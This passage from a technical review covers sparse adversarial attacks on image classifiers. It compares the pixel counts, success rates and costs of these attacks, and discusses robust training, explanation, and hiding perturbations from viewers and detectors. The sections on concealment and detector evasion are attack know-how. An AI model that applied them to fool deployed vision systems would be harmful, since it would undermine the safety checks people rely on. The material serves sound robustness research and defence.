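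The gap between targeted and untargeted attacks can be wider on a more accurate network. Zhu and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 tests on a network with 93% accuracy instead of 80%. The number of features the homotopy attack changed rose only from 72 to 74 for untargeted attacks, but the average for targeted attacks rose from 165 to 248.

These results also show how much the slower attack saves for each goal. The next table compares the homotopy attack with GreedyFool, which is much faster:

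| Network | Features saved, untargeted | Features saved, average target |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 80% accuracy | 44 (38%) | 124 (43%) |
| CIFAR-10, 93% accuracy | 118 (61%) | 420 (63%) |
| ImageNet | 741 (66%) | 8,131 (75%) |

A sparser attack saves about 3 to 11 times as many features when the attack is targeted as when it is untargeted, but the saving is only slightly larger as a percentage of the total. The rule therefore looks more convincing to an attacker who cares about the number of features than to one who cares about the percentage.

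The rule has its best support when sparsity is counted in pixels instead of features. In targeted attacks on ImageNet, the homotopy attack still leads by this count, with at most 2,706 pixels against at least 3,612 for the faster attack. In every other comparison in the table, the possible ranges overlap, so the slower attack may not have saved any pixels.

Zhu and colleagues timed only the targeted attacks, so we don't know how much extra time each saved feature takes in the untargeted case. It may be similar. The homotopy attack adds a limited number of features per stage, so a run that ends with 72 features can finish in fewer than half as many stages as one that ends with 165.

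### Success rates at the same budget

Fixed-budget results allow a more direct comparison. Any perturbation that reaches a chosen class also counts as an untargeted success, so at a given budget the true untargeted success rate can never be lower than the targeted one. Imtiaz and colleagues tested SAIF, their own attack, and GreedyFool with both goals, choosing the target classes at random. The following success rates come from tests in which each change could be as large as the colour range:

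| Network and budget in features | SAIF, untargeted | SAIF, targeted | GreedyFool, untargeted | GreedyFool, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Inception-v3, 100 | 100% | 56.0% | 35.3% | 0.4% |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3, 200 | 100% | 84.0% | 62.9% | 1.2% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, 100 | 100% | 80.1% | 42.1% | 0.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, 200 | 100% | 100% | 72.3% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16, 10 | 96.4% | 44.1% | 69.3% | 13.2% |
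| CIFAR-10, VGG-16, 20 | 100% | 61.1% | 85.8% | 29.9% |

On Inception-v3, SAIF's untargeted attack succeeded on 60.2% of images with 20 features, while its targeted attack did slightly worse with five times as many. The gap remained when the size of each change was limited. With 1,000 features and changes of at most 10 on a 0-to-255 scale, the untargeted attack succeeded on 89.0% of images and the targeted attack on 14.3%.

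SAIF's untargeted results on CIFAR-10 are hard to believe. By changing a single feature, it reportedly fooled the network on 91.2% of images, while the one-pixel attack of Su and colleagues, which can change three features, fooled it on at most 35.2%. SAIF's fractional mask entries may explain this, since they can let the number of changes in the final image exceed the budget. GreedyFool's results on the same network do not have this problem and show a similar gap.

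A targeted goal doesn't necessarily require a slow attack. In these tests, SAIF averaged 15 seconds per ImageNet image and the homotopy attack averaged 1,500, yet SAIF had a higher targeted success rate at every budget up to 600 features. The comparison may be unfair to the homotopy attack, since it failed on every ResNet-50 image at every budget, which suggests unsuitable settings. Even so, a difficult target class is a reason to look for a better attack, which may also be faster.

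### Objections to the rule

A targeted search takes longer even with the same algorithm. It has to find more pixels that help, and it fails more often, so more images run to the step limit. If an attack with a limit of 10,000 steps failed on 44% of images, as SAIF did on Inception-v3 with 100 features, the failures alone would account for 4,400 steps of the average per image. A targeted result is also worth more if only one wrong class is useful to the attacker, which can justify the extra time for a few important images but not for a large test set.

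Simpler sparse attacks can also fail when the attack is targeted. On one ImageNet image, Césaire and colleagues ran a version of JSMA that changes one feature at a time. After more than 3,000 iterations, it had not affected the probability of the original class. Their own attack, VFGA, which tries several random sizes for each change, reached the target class in fewer than 400 iterations. This is only one image, but it suggests that extra work per step can be worthwhile when the target is hard to reach.

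Untargeted sparse attacks often aren't slow, although the untargeted half of the rule is based on the assumption that they are. Césaire and colleagues also ran Sparse-RS as an untargeted attack on two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. It succeeded on every image, with an average of 49 model evaluations on one network, where it could change ten pixels per image, and 55 on the other, where it could change seven. That is far less computation than the 300 units of a 100-step PGD run. The averages exclude the search for the two pixel budgets, but an evaluator who already has a budget doesn't need that search.

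A dense attack can also reach a chosen class, often easily. When Imtiaz and colleagues removed SAIF's limit on the number of features it could change, the targeted version changed every pixel and succeeded on every ImageNet image, even when no feature could change by more than 10 out of 255. With the same limit on each change, the sparse version needed a budget of 5,000 features, about 2% of the total, to succeed on every image. Both versions achieved the attacker's goal, so the sparse one is preferable only to someone who specifically wants few changes.

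An evaluator who wants to measure robustness to sparse changes needs an untargeted sparse attack, a case the rule leaves out. Robust accuracy counts every misclassification, but a targeted attack on one random class tries to cause only one of the possible errors. On Inception-v3, with 100 features, a targeted SAIF run would make 44% of images appear robust, although the untargeted run fooled the network on all of them. A dense attack can't replace the untargeted sparse attack, because networks that withstand dense attacks may be very vulnerable to sparse ones.

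Targeted runs can still help in an untargeted evaluation, because each uses a different loss and may succeed where the untargeted run got stuck. The evaluator runs the attack toward each wrong class and counts the image as broken if any run succeeds. This adds nine runs per image on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet, so it is practical only with few classes or a short list of likely targets.

The rule also can't apply to sparse attacks in general, because some have no targeted version. Zhu and colleagues note that SparseFool works only for untargeted attacks, and Cinà and colleagues designed σ-zero for untargeted attacks. The rule does fit the three attacks in Norton and Qi's tool: JSMA, its faster variant and the basic form of FGSM.

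### How the target class changes the result

The choice of target in a targeted attack can affect sparsity as much as the choice of algorithm. On CIFAR-10, GreedyFool changed 199 features for the easiest target and 445 for the hardest, while the homotopy attack averaged 234 for its hardest. GreedyFool would therefore look sparser if it were tested on easy targets and the homotopy attack on hard ones. The nine targets differed less on ImageNet, where the hardest needed about 1.4 times as many changed features as the easiest under GreedyFool and 1.3 times as many under the homotopy attack.

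The target class also affects which parts of the image the attack changes. Imtiaz and colleagues attacked photographs of animals and found that SAIF mostly altered the face when the target was another animal, and the body when the target was an object. A defence that protects one part of the image could therefore stop attacks aimed at some classes but not others.

Untargeted attacks can push many images into the same few classes. When Papernot and colleagues increased the strength of their untargeted FGSM attack, the remote model labelled most of the altered digits as 4 or 8. At one setting, it labelled 89% of the 3s as 8s, so an attacker who wanted that label would rarely have needed a targeted attack. It therefore makes sense to run a fast untargeted attack first and check which images already have the desired label.

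Many real goals fall between untargeted and fully targeted attacks. An attacker may accept any of several classes, such as any road sign that does not tell a car to stop. The minimum number of pixels is then the smallest number needed to reach any one of those classes. In the invented example, an attacker who accepts either horse or deer needs 10 pixels, while causing any error takes 5 and reaching ship takes 20. Treating such a goal as fully targeted would overstate the number of pixels required.

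If the threat determines the target class, the evaluator should use only that class. Otherwise, random targets give a fair average on a large test set but can give an inaccurate one on a small set. In the same example, the pixel counts for individual classes have a standard deviation of 5.6, so the average over 20 images with one random target each would typically be off by about 1.3 pixels. With so few images, it is better to target every incorrect class and report the easiest, average and hardest results. On ImageNet, where this would take 999 runs per image, the evaluator can draw a fixed list of targets and publish it.

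Targeting a specific class takes even more time when the attack relies on a trained generator. According to Imtiaz and colleagues, TSAA needs a separate generator for each target class, and training such attacks takes more than seven days on one graphics card. An attacker who may want to target several classes would have to repeat the training for each.

### When the rule holds

A targeted goal strengthens the case for a slow sparse attack when all of these conditions are met:

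1. The model has more than two classes, and the harm depends on which wrong class it outputs.
2. The attacker can change only a few pixels, or the evaluator wants to know how few are enough. Otherwise, a dense targeted attack will do.
3. The total number of runs is small. This means images times target classes times repeats, so a "small" test can grow quickly. Zhu and colleagues' 1,000 CIFAR-10 images required 9,000 targeted runs.
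4. A fast sparse attack, run on the same images and target classes, has failed within the budget or changed too many pixels.
5. The slower attack changes fewer pixels for those target classes, counted in the same unit.

Suppose an attacker on ImageNet can change at most 3,000 pixels, with the same limit of 0.05 on each change. For an average target class, GreedyFool needs a mean of at least 3,612 pixels and the homotopy attack a mean of at most 2,706, so the slower homotopy attack can succeed on many images where GreedyFool fails. If any wrong class will do, both attacks average fewer than 1,200 pixels, and GreedyFool is the better choice because it is faster.

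## What the extra sparsity is good for

A slower attack that changes fewer pixels is worth running only if someone has a use for the extra sparsity. People who measure robustness or train for it rarely do, because they only need attacks that stay within a fixed budget of k pixels. The smallest set of pixels is more useful to someone who wants to know what misled the network. An attacker may also want to change as few pixels as possible to stay hidden, but a few large changes can be easier to notice than many small ones.

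### Measuring robustness

Once an evaluator has fixed k, an attack that already succeeds within k pixels doesn't change the robust accuracy by using fewer. A minimum-count attack helps when nobody knows which budget is realistic, because one run per image is enough to estimate robust accuracy at every k.

The strength of the attack matters far more than saving one more pixel. Zhong and colleagues tested several CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist sparse attacks, with a budget of 20 pixels. The table gives each network's robust accuracy under the better version of sPGD for that network and under sAA, a sequence of attacks that also includes Sparse-RS. The training methods in the last two rows are described below.

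| Network | sPGD | sAA |
|---|---|---|
| sTRADES | 81.7% | 61.7% |
| sAT | 75.3% | 36.2% |
| sTRADES with soft labels and noise | 72.2% | 65.5% |
| Fast-LS-l0, one-step training | 67.2% | 63.0% |

Under sPGD, sAT looks like the second most robust network and the one trained with one-step attacks looks like the least. Under sAA, the two swap places, with sAT last by 25 points, so an evaluator who relied on sPGD to choose between them would have picked the less robust one.

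Changing the attack lowered sAT's robust accuracy by 39 points. In earlier Sparse-RS tests on another CIFAR-10 network, raising the budget from 10 pixels to 15 lowered robust accuracy by 13.5 points, or 2.7 per pixel. Extra computation is therefore better used for running a second attack with the same pixel budget than for making successful perturbations sparser.

### Training networks to resist sparse attacks

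In adversarial training, a network learns from images that an attack has altered. The attack has to run again at every update, because the network keeps changing and old perturbations stop working. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 100 passes over them require five million attacks. At the 0.3 milliseconds per step in the earlier timings, sPGD would take about 8 hours with 20 steps per attack and 17 days with 1,000. The homotopy attack, at 22.6 seconds per image, would take more than three years.

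Extra sparsity has no value here either. The usual training budget on CIFAR-10 is 120 pixels, six times the budget used in testing.

When Zhong and colleagues cut the training attack to one step per image, the robust accuracy of sAT fell to zero and that of sTRADES fell from 61.7% to 31.0%. sAT's failure is a case of catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to withstand the weak attack used in training but not stronger ones.

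The attack made images easier to classify, which is one sign of the problem. The one-step sAT network correctly classified 77.5% of unaltered test images and 90.4% of the same images after a one-step attack. The attack uses the true label to compute its gradient, so the network may have learned to identify the label from the pattern of changes.

In dense training, catastrophic overfitting comes from changes of the wrong size, and several remedies adjust that size. These remedies were ineffective or insufficient here because the one-step attack chooses the wrong pixels. Letting the attack change more pixels during training makes it more likely to include good ones, but raising the number from 20 to 120 cut accuracy on unaltered images from 77.5% to 32.5%, and robust accuracy under sAA was still zero.

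#### Why the training loss is rough

Zhong and colleagues argue that sparse attacks also make the training loss harder to minimise. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be two nearly identical settings of the network's parameters, and let δ₁ and δ₂ be the worst permitted perturbations for each. If L is the loss on the attacked image, they show that

$$\|\nabla L(\theta_1)-\nabla L(\theta_2)\| \le A\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + B\|\delta_1-\delta_2\| + 4C,$$

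where A, B and C depend on the network. The first term vanishes as the two settings approach each other, but the second may not. A tiny update can change which pixels are worst, so the training gradient can jump.

The possible jump is larger when two permitted perturbations can lie further apart. Zhong and colleagues give formulas for the greatest distance under each kind of limit. For the limits commonly used in CIFAR-10 training, the formulas give these straight-line (l2) distances:

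| Limit during training | Greatest distance |
|---|---|
| 120 pixels (360 features) | 26.8 |
| l1 norm of 24 | 6.9 |
| l-infinity norm of 8/255 | 3.5 |
| l2 norm of 0.5 | 1.0 |

If two sparse perturbations use entirely different pixels and change each of their features by 1, they differ by 1 in 720 features, so the Euclidean distance between them is √720 ≈ 26.8.

One way to reduce the jumps is to train on a mixture of two losses, with weight α on the attacked image and 1 − α on the original. The second term of the bound then shrinks to αB‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ and the third to 2(1 + α)C. The bound is loose, because at α = 0, which is ordinary training, it still allows a jump of 2C, although a smooth network has no jumps.

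Measurements support the argument better than the bound does. Zhong and colleagues estimated that the training loss curves more sharply around the trained parameters for sparse attacks than for the other three kinds, even when the sparse attack could change only one pixel. They found that 20-step sAT also overfitted catastrophically when they removed its usual rule of stopping the attack as soon as the network errs.

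#### The remedy and what it costs

Their method, Fast-LS-l0, keeps the single attack step and combines three changes:

1. It uses the sTRADES loss, which balances the original image against the attacked one.
2. It replaces each fixed label with a soft label, a set of class probabilities averaged from the network's own earlier predictions.
3. It adds random noise to some pixels before the attack, so that training covers more locations.

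The soft labels contribute most. Adding only the soft labels to one-step sAT raised robust accuracy from zero to 29.3%, compared with 2.6% for only the mixed loss and 0.3% for only the noise. One-step sTRADES reached 31.0% without soft labels or noise, 61.4% with soft labels, and 63.0% with both.

Training took 50 minutes on one graphics card. Training with the same three changes and 20 attack steps took 5 hours and 22 minutes and reached 65.5% robust accuracy. The faster method's robust accuracy is 2.5 points lower, but it takes less than a sixth of the time. Both networks classified about 82% of unaltered images correctly.

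Fast-LS-l0 was 1.3 points more robust than the original 20-step sTRADES, but its accuracy on unaltered images was 7.3 points lower, at 82.5% against 89.8%. A developer who expects few attacks may prefer the sTRADES network, even though it takes longer to train.

The saving matters more on larger images. On 100 ImageNet classes, 20-step sAT took 325 hours and Fast-LS-l0 took 44.

### Explaining what misled the network

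Finding the smallest set of pixels is most useful for explaining a model's prediction. A dense perturbation changes the whole image, so it reveals little about which parts mattered. If changing five pixels is enough to change the prediction, a person can inspect all five, and each unnecessary pixel in the set makes the result harder to interpret.

Lin, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Adversarial Examples via Sparse Adversarial Attack*, designed an attack for this purpose. It first runs a short dense attack and then learns a weight for every changed feature. It minimises the classification loss plus λ times the number of positive weights. Since that number changes only in jumps, its slope is zero almost everywhere, so they replace the slope with a narrow bell curve:

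$$\frac{1}{|a|\sqrt{\pi}}\,e^{-(x/a)^2}.$$

A smaller *a* approximates the true count more closely and gives sparser results, but the attack takes longer. At the end, the attack drops every feature whose weight is below a threshold and enlarges the remaining changes. A feature with value x can change by at most the smaller of x and 1 − x, so a mid-range value can reach black or full brightness.

On ImageNet, the attack changed an average of 57 features to cause any misclassification and 136 to produce a chosen class. The next best attacks that succeeded on every image changed 164 and 678, respectively. Lin and colleagues call these features pixels, but their percentages show that they counted each colour channel separately, so the 57 features may belong to as few as 19 pixels. Sparse explanations don't have to be slow, since the attack took 4.6 seconds per image on one network, compared with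 69 for Sparse-RS and 519 for the homotopy attack.

These counts may still be far from the minimum. Lin and colleagues report an average of 632 features for FMN, while Cinà and colleagues measured a median of 12 for the same attack on another ImageNet network. The networks differ, and a few hard images can raise an average above the median, but a 50-fold difference suggests that the settings matter too. Lin and colleagues' comparison also leaves out σ-zero, which had a median of 5 in Cinà and colleagues' tests.

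#### Obscuring and leading noise

Lin and colleagues divide the changed pixels into two kinds. "Obscuring noise" covers features of the true class, and "leading noise" adds features of the wrong one. In their main example, a network mistakes a candle for toilet tissue. Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the regions most important to a prediction, picked out the wick in the original image. Some of the changed pixels cover the wick, while others lie within a shape that resembles a roll of tissue. In a second example, a network mistakes a canoe for a wing.

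Two images illustrate the idea but can't show how common either kind of noise is. Lin and colleagues also chose the boundaries of the two groups by eye, after seeing which regions Grad-CAM highlighted. Pixels in the region highlighted for "toilet tissue" may have raised the score for that class, or they may lie in an area the network was already using.

A direct test would run the model on four images: the original, one with only the obscuring pixels changed, one with only the leading pixels changed, and one with both changed. If the labels are right, the obscuring pixels alone should lower the score for "candle" and the leading pixels alone should raise the score for "toilet tissue". Changing the same number of random pixels in each region would show whether the exact choice of pixels matters.

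Even a successful test would explain only this perturbation. Another run may fool the network with different pixels, so the first set is sufficient for the error but not necessary. The changed pixels also often have colours that are rare in photographs, so they show how the network responds to unusual dots, which may have little to do with how it recognised the candle.

#### Does the attack change the object?

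Imtiaz and colleagues measured the overlap between the pixels changed by SAIF and the main object in the image. Let A be the set of changed positions and S the set inside a box drawn around the object. Their localisation score is

$$\text{Loc} = \frac{|A\cap S|}{|S|+|A\setminus S|}.$$

SAIF scored 0.126 in untargeted attacks and 0.118 in targeted ones, while SparseFool, GreedyFool and TSAA scored at most 0.006. Imtiaz and colleagues take this as evidence that SAIF is easier to interpret. They say its targeted score is lower because a targeted attack has to add features of the new class as well as weaken those of the old one. That explanation fits the distinction between leading and obscuring noise, but the gap between SAIF's two scores is small.

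The score is a poor measure for sparse attacks because it rises with the number of changes. If an object covers 100,000 of the 268,203 features in an image, an attack that changes 200 features, all inside the object, scores 0.002. An attack that changes 10,000 features at random across the whole image scores 0.035, more than 17 times as much.

SAIF's own score is surprisingly high for the same reason. The paper gives the budget as 200 in one place and 2,000 in another. Even if SAIF changed 2,000 features, all inside the object, a score of 0.126 would require a box of about 15,900 features, or 6% of the image, and many ImageNet objects are much larger. SAIF may have exceeded its budget, as it may have in the CIFAR-10 tests.

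A better measure compares the share of changed pixels that fall inside the object with the share of the image that the object covers. If the object covers 40% of the image and contains 40% of the changed pixels, the changes are not concentrated on the object.

### Hiding the change from people

Changing fewer pixels doesn't necessarily make an attack harder to see. A single pure red pixel stands out on a pale wall, while a slight change to every pixel may be invisible. Imtiaz and colleagues noticed that SAIF's changes to their images were slightly visible in areas of uniform colour, such as a beige couch.

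Some sparse attacks therefore also limit the size of each change, which forces them to change more features. The table gives the smallest budget in features at which SAIF succeeded on every ImageNet image, among the budgets that Imtiaz and colleagues tested:

| Largest change (0 to 255) | Inception-v3, untargeted | ResNet-50, untargeted | Inception-v3, targeted | ResNet-50, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
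| 255 | 100 | 50 | 600 | 200 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 600 | 600 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

In the untargeted tests, making each change about 25 times smaller required 30 to 40 times as many features. The true numbers may be higher if SAIF exceeded its budgets, but smaller changes clearly required more features. So an attacker who wants inconspicuous changes has to give up much of the sparsity.

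GreedyFool shows the same conflict at a fixed size limit, since it has to change more pixels when it avoids the places where changes would be most visible.

Sparsity can make an attack harder to see even when the maximum size of each change stays the same. When Imtiaz and colleagues let SAIF change every feature, they found the result noticeable even with changes of at most 10. With changes of up to 255, changing every feature hid the image completely, while they describe the sparse version as imperceptible. This is weak evidence because they designed the attack and judged its visibility by looking at examples. A test in which viewers try to pick out the altered image would be more convincing.

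To conceal an attack, the attacker needs to limit how visible the changes are and alter enough pixels to succeed within that limit, rather than alter as few pixels as possible.

### Hiding the change from a detector

An automatic detector may not look at pixels at all. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, compare a batch of incoming images with a reference set of clean ones, using the features that the classifier computes just before its final layer. Their detector combines two measurements:

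- **Spread.** It checks whether the features of the new batch are more or less dispersed than those of the clean images.
- **Stability.** It adds random noise to the images and compares how the features respond. Adversarial images tend to lie close to a decision boundary, so their features should be less stable.

To test whether a difference is large enough to trigger an alarm, the detector shuffles the two sets together many times and repeats the measurements after each shuffle. This shows how large a difference chance alone would produce. The defender chooses the false-alarm rate. At 5%, about 50 of 1,000 clean batches would trigger an alarm.

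Zhou and colleagues report that the detector caught almost every batch of ten images when the attack could change each feature by 4/255. In one of their experiments, an older test that mainly compares average features caught 59% of batches of 20 and 91% of batches of 100.

These main results are for attacks with l-infinity and l2 limits, so we can't assume the detection rates apply to attacks that limit the number of changed pixels. But the method suggests that extra sparsity could make an attack easier to detect. Removing every unnecessary pixel from the perturbation leaves the image only just across the decision boundary, where its features are likely to be unstable. Keeping a few spare pixels may move the image further across and make the attack harder to detect. Comparing both kinds of perturbation on the same images would test this.

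The number of adversarial images probably matters more for detection than the number of changed pixels. Zhou and colleagues tested batches in which as few as 20% of the images were adversarial. One altered image submitted with 50 clean ones is only about 2% of the batch, and may go unnoticed whichever attack produced it. A black-box attack that sends thousands of trial images to the same model gives the detector far more evidence, even if the final image has only five changed pixels.

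The detector also has limits for the defender. It flags a batch without identifying the altered images, and harmless changes in the data can set it off, as photographs from a new camera might.

### Grouped changes and norms between l1 and l2

Some uses call for changes that are limited in extent but don't have to involve the fewest pixels. A sticker on a road sign covers one compact area, and a person can interpret a changed patch more easily than dots scattered over the image. Group-sparse attacks, such as StrAttack, therefore count or penalise groups of neighbouring pixels. A common penalty adds up the straight-line size of the change in each group G:

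$$\sum_G \|\delta_G\|_2.$$

Suppose an attack changes 16 features by 0.5 each. The penalty is √(16 × 0.25) = 2 if all 16 belong to one group, and 16 × 0.5 = 8 if each belongs to a different group. The l0 and l1 norms are the same in both cases, so minimising either one would not favour the change confined to one group.

Grouping helps with explanation and physical attacks but can hurt concealment. Imtiaz and colleagues note that TSAA tends to change adjacent pixels, which makes its perturbations more noticeable than those of other sparse attacks. Grouping also rules out some of the smallest sets of pixels that would succeed, so a group-sparse attack may need to change more pixels. An evaluator should use one when the threat is a patch or sticker, and compare it only with attacks under the same restriction.

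Another compromise is to limit a p-norm with p between 1 and 2. If g is the gradient and the model is roughly linear, the most effective perturbation under such a limit has changes of size

$$|\delta_i| \propto |g_i|^{1/(p-1)},$$

as long as no feature reaches the end of its range. The choice of p then determines how strongly the attack concentrates on the most useful features:

| p | Change to a feature with twice the gradient |
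|---|---|
| Infinity | the same |
| 2 | 2 times as large |
| 1.5 | 4 times as large |
| 1.3 | 10 times as large |
| 1.1 | 1,024 times as large |

At p = 1.3 or 1.5, the attack concentrates most of the change in a limited number of features, but the change still varies smoothly between them. The set of allowed changes is also convex, so ordinary gradient methods work better than they do under a limit on the number of changed pixels.

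Such a perturbation changes every feature with a nonzero gradient at least slightly, so it isn't strictly sparse. Saving the image with 256 levels per channel removes the smallest changes. If the largest change spans the whole range, rounding removes changes to features whose gradient is below 15% of the largest at p = 1.3, or below 4% at p = 1.5. The number of pixels that remain changed depends on the image, so an evaluator who needs a fixed k has to count them after rounding and discard results that exceed k.
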